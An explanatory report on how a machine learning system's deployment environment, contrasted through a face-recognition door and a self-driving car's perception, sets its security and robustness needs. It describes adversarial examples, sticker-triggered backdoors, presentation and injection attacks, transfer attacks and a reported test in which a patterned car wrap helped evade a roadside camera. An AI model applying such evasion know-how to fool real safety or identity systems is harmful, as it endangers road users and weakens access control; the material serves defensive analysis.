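# How the deployment environment sets the security requirements of a machine learning system

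## Two machine learning systems, their parts and how they can be attacked

A machine learning system is software built around a model, a large mathematical function whose parameters an algorithm has fitted to examples. Programmers don't write the rules by which the model tells one face from another, or a stop sign from a speed limit sign. Such systems can therefore do things that programmers could never spell out, but they also have weaknesses that ordinary software lacks. How much those weaknesses matter depends on the deployment environment, meaning the physical, technical and human conditions in which people use the system, including who can reach its sensors. *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview by Germany's federal cyber security agency (BSI), presents biometric identification and autonomous driving as two security-relevant uses of AI and notes that their conditions "differ considerably".

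Two examples used throughout this report illustrate the difference: a face recognition door at a company entrance, and the perception system of a car on a public road, which turns sensor signals into a description of the car's surroundings. The company chooses the camera, the lighting and where people stand, whereas nobody chooses such conditions on the road. The two systems still have the same basic structure. A sensor produces a signal, and preprocessing (everything done to the signal before the model receives it) puts it into a standard form. The model computes an output, a rule turns the output into a decision, and the decision operates a lock or a brake.

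### The door

When an employee steps up to the door, the camera takes a picture, and detection software finds the face and draws a box around it. In the next step, alignment, the software locates the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw, then shifts, turns and scales the picture until these points are at standard positions. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems*, report that alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a well-known face recognition model, from 98.87% to 99.63%, which eliminated about two-thirds of the errors. Some systems also correct for pose, lighting or expression, for example by computing a frontal view from a half-turned face.

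The model receives its first input at this point. It converts the face into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for two pictures of the same person and different for pictures of two people. The software compares this embedding with the one the company stored for each employee at enrolment. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026), a test of eight face recognition systems, describes the usual method, which takes a face of 112 by 112 pixels and measures likeness by cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and it equals 1 when they point the same way. The lock opens if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, the system needs a fallback, such as calling a guard. In that test, the researchers set separate thresholds for passport pictures, surveillance stills and video, so the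 decision rule already depended on where the picture came from.

When an employee taps a badge first, they claim an identity, and the software makes only one comparison, with the embedding of the badge's owner. This is called one-to-one verification. Without a badge, the software has to search the whole staff list for a match, which is called one-to-many identification.

Either way, the door can admit a stranger or refuse an employee, and a small trial can measure both errors. If strangers make 10,000 attempts to match an employee's stored embedding and 10 succeed, the false match rate is 0.1%. If employees make 1,000 attempts to match their own embeddings and 30 fail, the false non-match rate is 3%. Raising the threshold lowers the first rate but raises the second. At a stricter setting, perhaps only 1 of the strangers' 10,000 attempts succeeds, while 45 of the employees' 1,000 attempts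 fail. That setting roughly matches NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards institute's rules for logging in to digital services, which require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better and recommend a false non-match rate under 5%. The guidelines are deliberately stricter about false matches because a person whom the system wrongly refuses can usually try again or prove their identity another way.

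Identification raises the chance of falsely matching a stranger, because the system compares each stranger's picture with all 500 employees on the list. If each comparison has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false match and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.9999^500, or about 5%. A setting that looks strict for badge holders would therefore let in about one stranger in twenty. NIST slides on one-to-many search list access control among the automated uses in which false positives must be rare.

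A false match lets a stranger into the building, and a false non-match leaves an employee outside until the guard comes. A door with a very low false match rate can still be easy to fool, because the rate only measures how often the system accepts strangers who present their own faces. NIST warns that the rate does not account for active impersonation, whether by a presentation attack (showing the camera a photograph or a mask) or by an injection attack (feeding false data into the system behind the camera).

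### The car

Waymo's sixth-generation driverless taxi system has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars (Waymo, 2024). Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, while radar uses radio waves and also measures speed. The different types of sensor compensate for each other's weaknesses. According to *SoK*, a survey of attacks on car perception (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), cameras give rich detail but do poorly in low light, while radar works in fog and rain but has a coarser resolution. Preprocessing has to combine the data from these sensors, for instance by projecting the lidar's points onto the camera image, which requires the exact position and orientation of the two sensors relative to each other. Some systems merge the data before the model detects anything (early fusion), while others run a separate detector for each sensor and then match up the results (late fusion).

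The output is a list of objects, each with a position, a label such as "pedestrian" and usually a confidence score. In the classical design, described in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), a prediction module then forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds, a planning module picks a path, and a control module converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. Newer designs train these stages together. The distinction is not always sharp. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a model that fuses camera, lidar and radar input over time and still produces explicit objects, which allow safety checks while the car drives.

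In the classical design, each stage relies on the output of the one before, so a perception error can, according to Khan and colleagues, lead to sudden braking or a collision. In 2018, for example, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the radar detected the woman roughly six seconds before the impact, but the software could label an object as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk. For the next five seconds, the label switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. The software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would move along the neighbouring lane and that an unknown object would not move. Each time the label changed, the software also recorded a new object and lost the history of her movement.

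The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, determined that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system while looking at a phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. The crash therefore can't be attributed to machine error alone, but it shows how much harm a perception error can do when nothing downstream catches it, even without an attacker. A car at 39 miles per hour has no second attempt, whereas an employee at a locked door can step back and try again.

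### Training data, test data and the inputs in neither

A developer builds either model by collecting correctly labeled examples and running an algorithm that adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit the labels. The developer holds back some examples as a test set and measures the finished model on them. A score of 99% on the test set estimates how often the model will be right on new inputs of the same kind, such as those from the same cameras, with the same sort of people and the same weather. If the inputs in use differ from the training data (distribution shift), the estimate may no longer hold.

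Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), of the BSI, argue in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* that a test set gives only heuristic guarantees about new inputs, and no formal statement about correctness or robustness. A model can also score well for the wrong reason. In their example, pictures of yield signs carry a particular text tag. A model can learn to recognize the tag instead of the sign, pass the test because the test pictures also have the tag, and then fail on pictures without it.

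They also count how much a test leaves out. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three colour values per pixel and 8 bits per value:

224 × 224 × 3 × 8 = 1,204,224 bits

There are thus 2^1,204,224 possible images of this size, a number with more than 362,000 digits. A training set of a billion pictures would contain a negligible fraction of them. Most of these images are coloured static that no camera would produce, so the count overstates the practical problem. Pictures of real traffic signs are a tiny subset of the possible images, and training covers part of that subset.

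Berghoff and colleagues infer two dangers from this. The first is a harmless input that happens to lie too far from anything in the training data. Developers of driving systems know this danger well. Waymo (2026), for example, uses a second model, which combines vision and language, to supply hints in situations far outside the standard training data. This model is too slow to control the car in real time. The second danger, which Berghoff and colleagues find much more worrying, is that someone can compute an input on which the model fails.

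The door's 112 by 112 pixel face image, at the same colour depth, takes 301,056 bits, so there are 2^301,056 possible images. By fixing the camera and the lamp, the company narrows the range of images that its employees will ordinarily produce, but the model will still compute an answer for any possible image. Control over the scene therefore helps a great deal against the first danger, but much less against the second.

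### What an attacker can aim at

Security specialists classify attacks by the goal they violate: confidentiality, availability or integrity. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can access the data. An attacker who extracts employees' faces from the door's model violates it. Availability means that the service works when people need it, so an attack that makes the door refuse everyone violates availability. Integrity means that data are correct and complete and that nobody has tampered with them. It is violated when a stranger's face opens the lock or a stop sign is classified as a speed limit. These categories overlap slightly, since a system that produces enough wrong outputs is also unusable. Berghoff and colleagues consider integrity the most relevant concern for this kind of computer vision, and it is the main subject from here on.

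The best-known attack on integrity is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered to make the model get it wrong. The model divides the space of all images into regions, one for each answer, but training sets the borders only approximately. The attacker starts from an image that the model classifies correctly and searches for a small change that moves it across a border. The altered image may look the same to a person.

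Berghoff and colleagues stress that adversarial examples rarely arise by chance and that the added noise is highly non-random. A model may withstand many random specks of dirt on the lens and still fail on one computed pattern that covers no more of the picture. Even a long test with random disturbances is therefore poor evidence of how the model would withstand an attack.

Attacks also differ in purpose. Kilany and Mahfouz distinguish obfuscation, where attackers want the system not to recognise them, from impersonation, where they want it to accept them as a particular legitimate user. Only impersonation gets an attacker through a company door, and it is generally harder because the system has to give one specific wrong answer. If the door works by identification, however, the attacker can be mistaken for any employee on the list. On the road, an attack may do enough harm without causing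 a specific wrong answer.

In much of the research, the attacker alters image files directly. An attacker outside the system has to alter something in front of the sensor, and the alteration must survive changes in viewing angle, dirt and temperature that nobody can fully simulate. Berghoff and colleagues judge that such physical attacks take much more work than altering files, though several research groups have carried them out successfully.

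None of the existing defences fully solves the problem. The most popular, adversarial training, adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data, which usually makes the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) say that designing models that resist such attacks and stay accurate is an open problem.

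An attacker can also interfere during training. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds manipulated examples to the training data so that the model links a chosen trigger to a chosen output. Berghoff and colleagues give an example for each running case. One model classifies a stop sign with a yellow sticky note as a speed limit of 100, and the other identifies anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one particular person. The first model still classifies stop signs without the note correctly, and because natural test pictures almost never contain the trigger, its test score doesn't drop. The attack is demanding because, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, the attacker needs control over training data and later over the deployed system's inputs.

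How an attacker can target a finished model depends largely on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the model's parameters, and can calculate directly which change to the input will do the most damage. Few real attackers know this much, but analysts assume such knowledge to test the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Even so, Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Grey-box attackers fall in between and may know the model's design but not its parameters.

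Some attackers need almost no queries to the target. They train their own model on similar data, compute adversarial examples against it, and then try them on the real system. The examples often still work, even when the two models are of different types, a property known as transferability. Keeping the model secret therefore makes an attack harder but does not rule it out, both for the system at the door and for the one on the road.

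## What makes a deployment environment uncertain

A deployment environment is uncertain to the extent that a system's designers can neither control nor predict the conditions the system will meet. In a controlled setting, such as a company door, the operator sets most of these conditions, including the camera, the lighting, the distance and who may approach. A public road is an open-world setting, where the operator can't even list the conditions in advance.

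Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022), in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, make the same distinction using two cleaning robots. The robot in a park has to cope with changing weather, seasons and uneven ground, while the one in an apartment faces little of this variation. They conclude that a more open environment has more potential points of failure and therefore a higher risk. That is reasonable for the robots, but the examples don't include anyone trying to make a robot fail. The phrase "uncertain environment" covers at least four different things, and each needs a different response.

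### Range, novelty, drift and exposure

Range is the spread of ordinary conditions, which designers expect and can collect examples of. A camera that reads a pressure gauge in a fenced outdoor substation has a wide range because it has to work in sun, snow, fog and darkness. But it always points at the same gauge, the same kinds of weather return every year, and only people with a key can get near it.

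A full description of the range of operating conditions includes how often each condition occurs. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a model that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Neither result is the model's accuracy in Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs and where the accuracy would be 90.7%. Wiesbrock concludes that test cases must cover the relevant conditions in the proportions in which they occur.

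Novelty is the chance that a system will meet something its designers did not foresee and its training data does not resemble. A robot that surveys the deep sea floor works in constant darkness under its own lamp, the scene hardly changes from month to month, and no stranger will interfere with it. But it may well film an animal that no biologist has described.

Surprises are hard to measure because the data contain no examples of them, but a developer can put an upper bound on how often they occur. Suppose a system has run for n hours without a surprise, and each hour has the same independent probability p of one. The probability of seeing none in n hours is (1 − p)^n, and setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. After 1,000 hours without a surprise, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 per 1,000 hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 cars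 would meet an average of about three surprises every hour.

Drift is change over time. For example, a camera on a sealed factory line may inspect identical bottles while its lamp slowly fades and a film collects on the lens. The pictures from any one day look alike, but those from January and December differ. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019) point out in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* that the gap between test data and operational data can keep widening after development ends. They recommend checking whether the two still match, and either updating the model or at least detecting the difference. Drift can also lower accuracy without introducing unfamiliar inputs. In Wiesbrock's example, accuracy would fall from 94% to 86% if the animals changed from mostly cats to mostly dogs.

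Exposure is the number of outsiders who can alter what the sensor receives. A vending machine that takes banknotes has high exposure because anyone who walks past can feed it a piece of paper. This is true even though its sensor and lamp sit in a sealed case and the notes come in a handful of designs, which central banks seldom change.

Exposure and novelty overlap, since a forger also produces inputs that nobody has seen before. The distinction works only if novelty is limited to inputs that arise without anyone intending to cause an error. It matters because the 3/n bound assumes that surprises arrive at random, while someone who has found an input that fools the machine can use it again right away. The remedies also differ, since more training pictures of snow help with range and regular checks help with drift, but neither stops someone from passing a forged banknote.

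### What an operator can control

An operator can try to control four things: the sensor, the scene around it, the person or object it observes, and the channel that carries the signal to the model. At the company door, the operator has firm control over three of them, because the company mounts its own camera, chooses the lamp and runs the cable inside the building. It has less control over the person. It can ask employees to take off their hats and stand on a mark, but whoever walks up decides whether to present a face or a photograph. On the road, the carmaker chooses the sensors and the wiring inside the car, but other people control the scene and almost every object in it.

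An operator can also own a sensor without fully controlling it. OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) describes a protester who fixed a sign to a rake and held it in front of a roadside camera that normally records every passing driver. The camera was made by Flock Safety, which sells automated number plate readers to police. In security terms, this was an attack on availability. It made the camera useless for a while and required no knowledge of machine learning.

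Each form of control reduces a different kind of uncertainty. Fixed lighting makes the images vary less, but it doesn't stop anyone from holding up a photograph to the camera. A protected cable makes an injection attack harder, but it doesn't keep fog from degrading the images. An operator who calls an environment "controlled" should therefore be able to say which of the four things they control, and against whom.

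### The operational design domain

Developers of automated vehicles deal with the range of driving conditions partly by specifying an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions, such as road type, weather and speed, in which a system is designed to work. A developer might specify motorway driving in daylight, in dry weather or light rain, at up to 80 km/h. Outside these conditions, the car needs a fallback, such as handing over to a driver or stopping.

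The description often takes the form of a tree. According to *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026), the main branches commonly include weather, road infrastructure, traffic participants, connectivity and vegetation, and each divides into more specific features. Conditions that nobody listed pose a difficulty. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two modes for handling them in OpenODD, an industry format for writing such descriptions. Anything the developer hasn't specified lies outside the domain in restrictive mode and inside it in permissive mode. If the description covers dry roads and rain but omits snow, the car may drive on snowy roads only in permissive mode. Restrictive mode is the more cautious way to handle unlisted conditions, but it only helps if the car can detect that it has left the domain.

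Kuwajima and colleagues would add proportions and performance targets to the list. In their example, 40% of the test data come from fine days, 30% from fine nights, 20% from rainy days and 10% from rainy nights. The model has to recognize 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles by day, and 85% of both at night. They give pedestrians priority on fine days because many people are walking then.

The number of possible test scenarios grows quickly as conditions are added. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) lists 21 driving behaviours for highway, urban and hub settings and combines them with operating conditions to produce families of test scenarios. Just ten conditions with four possible values each would give 4^10, or about a million, combinations. Multiplying by the 21 behaviours gives about 22 million, without counting different pedestrian positions. Many of these would be impossible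 or irrelevant, but a developer still couldn't test all the rest.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that engineers often turn to machine learning precisely because they can't fully specify the domain. The domain they describe may also differ from the one the training data covers. For example, the description may include "rain" when the training pictures show only drizzle. A car in a downpour would then be inside its stated domain but far from anything in its training data.

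An operational design domain is also a poor defence against exposure. If someone puts a sticker on a stop sign beside a permitted road on a clear day, the weather, light, speed and road type all still meet the domain's conditions. A developer could add the condition that nobody has tampered with the signs, but the car would have no direct way to check it.

### Known and unknown situations

The road-safety standard ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but its design is inadequate for the situation. Engineers who apply it sort situations by whether the developers know about them and whether the system behaves safely in them. This gives four areas, shown here with invented examples.

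| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car stops for a pedestrian at a crosswalk, as it did in tests. | Low sun blinds the camera, and the engineers have seen it happen. |
| **Unknown** | Nobody thought of an ostrich on the road, but the car would brake for one. | Nobody thought of a mirrored trailer, and the car would drive into it. |

Engineers spend most of their effort turning unknown unsafe situations into known ones through testing and analysis. They can then improve the design or exclude those conditions from the operational design domain. They can't show that no unknown unsafe situations are left, so they aim for evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably small.

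In this scheme, "known" means known to the developers. The software in the fatal Uber crash in Tempe made no allowance for people crossing roads away from crosswalks, although every driver knows that they do. If the engineers had not considered the consequence, this everyday event was in their unknown unsafe area. A wide range of ordinary conditions can therefore be as dangerous as real novelty if developers study it carelessly.

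The scheme suits accidents better than attacks, and ISO 21448 excludes cyberattacks from its scope. A developer may accept an unsafe situation because it would arise only once in a billion kilometres. But an attacker who learns of the situation can cause it deliberately, which makes the estimate of its frequency much less useful.

### When the right answer is "none of these"

An ordinary classifier has a fixed list of classes and assigns every input to one of them. Many classifiers first compute a raw score z for each class and then convert the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

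p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A model that classifies road signs as stop, yield or speed limit signs might give a clear picture of a stop sign the scores 5, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into a 97.6% probability of "stop". For a picture of a pizza box, the scores might be −3, −7 and −8. All three classes fit badly, yet the probability of "stop" is again 97.6%, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. The three probabilities have to add up to 100% even when the picture belongs to none of the classes.

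Open-set recognition means classifying inputs from the known classes and rejecting all others. In this invented case, a minimum raw score would be enough to reject the pizza box. Other methods measure how far an input lies from the training examples of the nearest class. All of these methods involve the same trade-off as the door's similarity threshold. The door in identification mode is an open-set problem, because the system must identify the 500 employees on the list and reject everyone else.

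Open-set recognition, which rejects inputs that don't belong to any known class, is mainly a response to novelty. A stop sign in fog still belongs to a known class, so the system should recognize it despite the distribution shift. Rejection also offers little protection against a capable attacker, who can search for an input that scores well as a known class.

The value of rejecting an input depends on what the system does next. A door-access system can keep the door shut and call a guard, but a car that cannot identify an object still has to avoid it, and in Tempe the label "unknown object" did not prevent the crash.

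### Four harder cases

At an automated airport gate, a traveller places a passport on a reader, and the system compares the live face with the photograph stored in the passport's chip. The operator controls the camera, lighting and wiring, much as at the company door. The photograph may be up to ten years old, but if the ages of travellers' photographs stay about the same from year to year, old photographs are part of the environment's normal range, not drift. Exposure is greater than at the company door because any traveller can present a false passport or an altered face, and in some countries applicants supply their own passport photographs. Officers watching the gate make an attack less likely to succeed, but they don't reduce the number of people who could try one.

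An identity check on the user's own phone produces similar pictures, with one face in the middle of the frame, but the company that runs the check controls very little. The user chooses the phone, the room and the light, and can try to replace the camera's signal with a prepared video. An app can ask the user to move closer or turn their head, which narrows the range of pictures a little. New phones and camera software cause drift. This is the clearest case of an environment that looks orderly in the pictures but is open to outsiders. The discussion of access control covers how well such checks withstand attacks.

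A robot in a warehouse without people is almost the reverse. The operator chooses the lamps, floor markings and shelves, and keeps strangers out. Boxes still fall and liquids leak, so some novelty remains. New products and packaging arrive all year, which makes drift the main concern. Exposure is low but not zero, because suppliers decide what to print on the boxes and can therefore influence what the robot's camera receives without entering the building.

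The fixed roadside camera is the hardest to classify. Its operator chooses the pole, angle and software, and the camera covers the same stretch of road all day, but every driver decides what their own car looks like. Hughes (2026), in *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras*, reports that Flock's system scans 20 billion vehicles a month, which must count many vehicles more than once. Hughes also calculates that the company's claimed accuracy of 99% would still mean 200 million mistakes a month. So the camera has a reliability problem even if no driver tries to deceive it.

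In August 2026, at the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas, the security researcher Bill Swearingen and the car channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a Flock camera (TechSpot, *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern*, 2026). Cluley's *An "invisible" car?* (2026) reports that the live camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing. The pattern left the number plate visible, but the software failed to detect a vehicle. A person watching the footage would have easily seen the car.

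Swearingen spoke of about 31 million tests and of defeating all 11 open-source detection algorithms in the trial. But Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) reports that these tests were digital, and Swearingen said there that the search continued for one pattern that works across many models at once. Success against image files is weak evidence that a printed wrap will work on a moving car. TechSpot links some of the open-source software to Flock's systems, but testing that software does not test the complete camera on the street. The August evidence about the complete camera was a single public test, and Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* noted that Donut Media had not yet released its video.

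The video showed a less impressive result. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that the camera's software identified the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. According to Swearingen, the camera doesn't save a photo if the confidence is below 75%. The camera still detected the car when its bodywork was wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows. Carscoops attributes the difficulty to other cues the system uses, such as the wheels and the car's heat. It is unclear whether the video shows the Def Con run or a separate test.

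The wrap is a poor disguise for everyday use because it obstructs the driver's view and any police officer would notice the car. Neither report establishes how often the method works, or whether it works at night or in rain. Still, the test showed that an outsider could stop a real camera from registering a car by changing only the car, which the operator did not control even though the camera was fixed in place.

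The table below gives rough judgements for these four environments and the two running cases. The exposure column reflects how many people could try to alter the input, regardless of how many do or how often they succeed. An environment can score low on range and novelty but high on exposure, and a single rating of "uncertainty" would hide that difference. Whether a higher score means a greater threat depends on other facts, such as what an attacker stands to gain.

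| Environment | Range | Novelty | Drift | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company door | Low: fixed camera and lamp | Low: almost always a face | Low: staff change gradually | Medium: anyone who reaches the entrance, near a guard |
| Public road | High: all kinds of weather, light and traffic | High: unforeseen objects and behaviour | High: roadworks, new vehicles, new signs | High: anyone on or beside the road |
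| Airport gate | Medium: fixed lighting, but faces and photographs of many ages | Low: a face and a passport | Low: similar mix from year to year | High: every traveller, though officers watch |
| Identity check on the user's phone | High: any room, light or phone | Low: a face, usually with a document | High: new phones and camera software | High: anyone with a phone, unobserved |
| Warehouse robot, no people | Low: fixed lamps, floor and shelves | Medium: spills and fallen goods | High: new products and packaging | Low: mainly suppliers, through packaging |
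| Fixed roadside camera | Medium: one stretch of road in all weather | Medium: unusual vehicles and loads | Medium: new car models, ageing equipment | High: every passing driver, and anyone who can reach the pole |

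## How the environment sets the robustness a system needs

A technical report that the EU has adopted for testing neural networks describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances, which no system can do. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), which argues for more specific standards for the EU's AI Act, replaces this definition with two questions: which part of the system's performance has to stay stable (robustness of what), and which changes it has to withstand (robustness to what).

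One paper compares two neural networks that look for disease in medical images. Researchers attacked one, a kidney cancer classifier, with adversarial examples computed by six methods. Another group trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both groups tested robustness, but neither test would have found the weaknesses the other group was looking for.

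### Robustness of what, and to what

According to Tamponi and colleagues, the answers depend on the use case (which includes the deployment environment), the data and the model. The door and the car differ in all three.

At the door, the false match rate has to stay stable, but the company can tolerate some increase in the false non-match rate. Suppose dirt on the lens raises the false non-match rate from 3% to 6%. If employees make 2,000 attempts a day, failed attempts rise from about 60 to about 120, a nuisance that a guard can handle. If the dirt raised the false match rate tenfold instead, the company might not notice until a stranger got in. The car can tolerate less degradation because it must avoid both missing a pedestrian and braking hard for one who isn't there.

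Some errors are harmless even in a car. *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) defines a set of safe answers for each correct answer. If the software mistakes a sunny day for a rainy one, the car only drives more cautiously, but the opposite mistake can be dangerous. Requiring that the answer never change therefore demands more robustness than the car needs.

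The two systems also have to withstand different changes. The system at the door mainly has to withstand photographs, masks and altered faces, along with ordinary changes such as new glasses and beards. The car has to withstand fog, glare and dirt as well as altered signs.

The company's data includes a few pictures of each employee from its own camera but hardly any of people trying to deceive the system. A carmaker can record enormous amounts of ordinary driving, but the recordings will still contain few dangerous situations. Data quality also matters. Tamponi and colleagues note that poor data can make an adversarially trained model look more robust than it is, because the model has only learned to resist weak attacks.

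The deployment environment limits how much computing time a defence may take. A face recognition system at a door can spend a second on each face. For cars, *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a representative limit of 100 milliseconds for perception. Its defence generates ten varied copies of an object detector and combines their results, so that a pattern computed against one copy is less likely to fool the others. On a small embedded computer, this reduced the speed from 66.9 to 5.4 frames a second, or about 185 milliseconds per frame, which would be fast enough for a door but is over the limit for cars. A second version runs the copies only after a tracked object has suddenly vanished. It averaged 13.9 frames a second under attack, or about 72 milliseconds per frame, which is within the limit.

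### Two averages

Two formulas express the difference between ordinary and adversarial robustness. The first is the average loss over the inputs that the environment supplies:

R(θ) = E_(x,y)~D [ ℓ(m_θ(x), y) ]

Here x is an input, such as a camera image, and y is the correct answer. The model's parameters are θ, and m_θ(x) is its output for x. The loss ℓ measures how bad that output is. D is the distribution of inputs in the deployment environment, meaning which inputs occur and how often, and E is the average over D. In the simplest case, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and R(θ) is the error rate.

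The second formula is the average of the worst loss that an attacker can cause:

R_adv(θ) = E_(x,y)~D [ max_(x′ ∈ A(x)) ℓ(m_θ(x′), y) ]

A(x) is the set of inputs that an attacker in this environment can turn x into, including x itself, and the maximum is the greatest loss on any of them. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines this set as the realistic inputs within a fixed distance of x, which makes it easier to search. In a real environment, the set contains whatever inputs people there can produce from x. On a road, people can add stickers or project light, but they can't change individual pixels in the car's computer unless someone has broken into it. At the door, x could be a stranger's face, with a loss of 1 if the lock opens.

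The environment enters the formulas through D, which depends on range, novelty and drift, and through A, which depends on exposure. If nobody can alter the input, A(x) contains only x and the two averages are equal, as *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) notes. An operator can reduce R_adv without changing the model by removing options from A, for example by sealing a cable or posting a guard.

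R_adv is never lower than R, so a low R_adv guarantees a low R, but not the reverse. Suppose a vandal can put a sticker in any of 500 positions on a road sign, and exactly one position on each sign makes the model fail. If the model reads all clean signs correctly, R is zero. Stickers in random positions would cause an error 0.2% of the time. But a vandal who can try the positions on a similar model will find the bad one on every sign, so R_adv is 100%.

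Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, found a similar gap using artificial data. Each input was a list of 500 numbers giving a point on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the model had to tell which sphere the point was on. They trained a small neural network on 50 million points, tested it on 20 million random ones and saw no errors. By the 3/n rule, the error rate was below about 1.5 in ten million. Yet when they searched along the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

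They also derived how far away the errors can be at most. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, this gives 2.33 / 22.4, or about 0.10. For an error rate of one in ten million, it gives 5.20 / 22.4, or about 0.23. Making the model 100,000 times more accurate would only slightly more than double the distance that an attacker has to cover.

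Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, so these distances don't apply to images of faces or roads. But the experiment shows that a model can pass 20 million random tests and still have errors close to almost every input. Further training doesn't necessarily help. Gilmer and colleagues started a simpler network from settings that made no errors, then trained it in the usual way. The average loss fell while the worst loss rose sharply, and after 1,000 steps the search found errors again.

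The two averages also require different evidence. A developer can estimate D by recording what the camera sees, but recordings can't show what an attacker could do. Zhao (2026) likewise warns in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a robustness guarantee may need a threat model that natural distribution shift does not imply.

### One error in ten million

Suppose that the door's model and the car's model each fail on one input in ten million. With 2,000 presentations a day, the door has 0.0002 errors a day, or one in 5,000 days, which is nearly 14 years. Now take a fleet of 1,000 cars, each of which makes ten decisions a second for ten hours a day:

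1,000 × 10 × 36,000 = 360 million decisions a day

The fleet has about 36 errors a day, 180,000 times as many as the door. The error rate is the same, so the whole difference comes from the number of decisions. Tan and colleagues therefore list the scale of deployment as a risk factor separate from the openness of the environment. To match the door's one error in 5,000 days, the fleet's model could fail only once in 1.8 trillion decisions.

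Scale does make testing easier. By the 3/n rule, a developer needs 30 million independent trials without an error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in ten million. That many trials would take 41 years at the door, while the fleet makes 30 million decisions in 50 minutes.

Those 50 minutes would prove much less than they appear to, because successive frames aren't independent. A tenth of a second later, the camera records nearly the same scene, and a model that has just missed a pedestrian will probably miss them again. The 36 errors might be isolated frames on different cars, most of them harmless because the next frame is correct, or they might be consecutive frames on a single car that fails to detect someone for 3.6 seconds. The average error rate is the same, but the second case is far more dangerous. The door has a milder version of this problem, since the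 same employees come back every day and a stranger who resembles one of them can come back too.

These figures hold only if the inputs arrive by chance. If an attacker can search for a rare error, perhaps on a similar model at home, the door's 5,000 days fall to however long the search takes. In the fleet, an altered sign can affect every car that runs the same software and drives past it.

### Training against the worst case

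Adversarial training is meant to reduce the second average directly. For each training image, an algorithm searches for the permitted change that produces the highest loss, but it usually misses the true maximum. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) therefore describes the method as working with a lower bound on the worst loss.

Robustness tests have the same problem, because a weak attack makes any defence look good. Uesato and colleagues retested several defences with a stronger attack. It estimates the best change from many small random trials, so it works even where the usual calculation fails. Accuracy under attack fell from 75% to below 10% for one defence and from 75% to zero for another. Adversarial training did much better, at just under 47%.

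*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured the loss of accuracy on ordinary images for all 186 adversarially trained models in a public ranking, the newest from 2024. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, the most robust model correctly classifies 93.6% of ordinary images and 75.28% of attacked ones. The best ordinary model correctly classifies 99.5% of ordinary images, so the robust one makes about 13 times as many errors when nobody attacks it. If the same ratio held for the fleet, 36 errors a day would become about 460.

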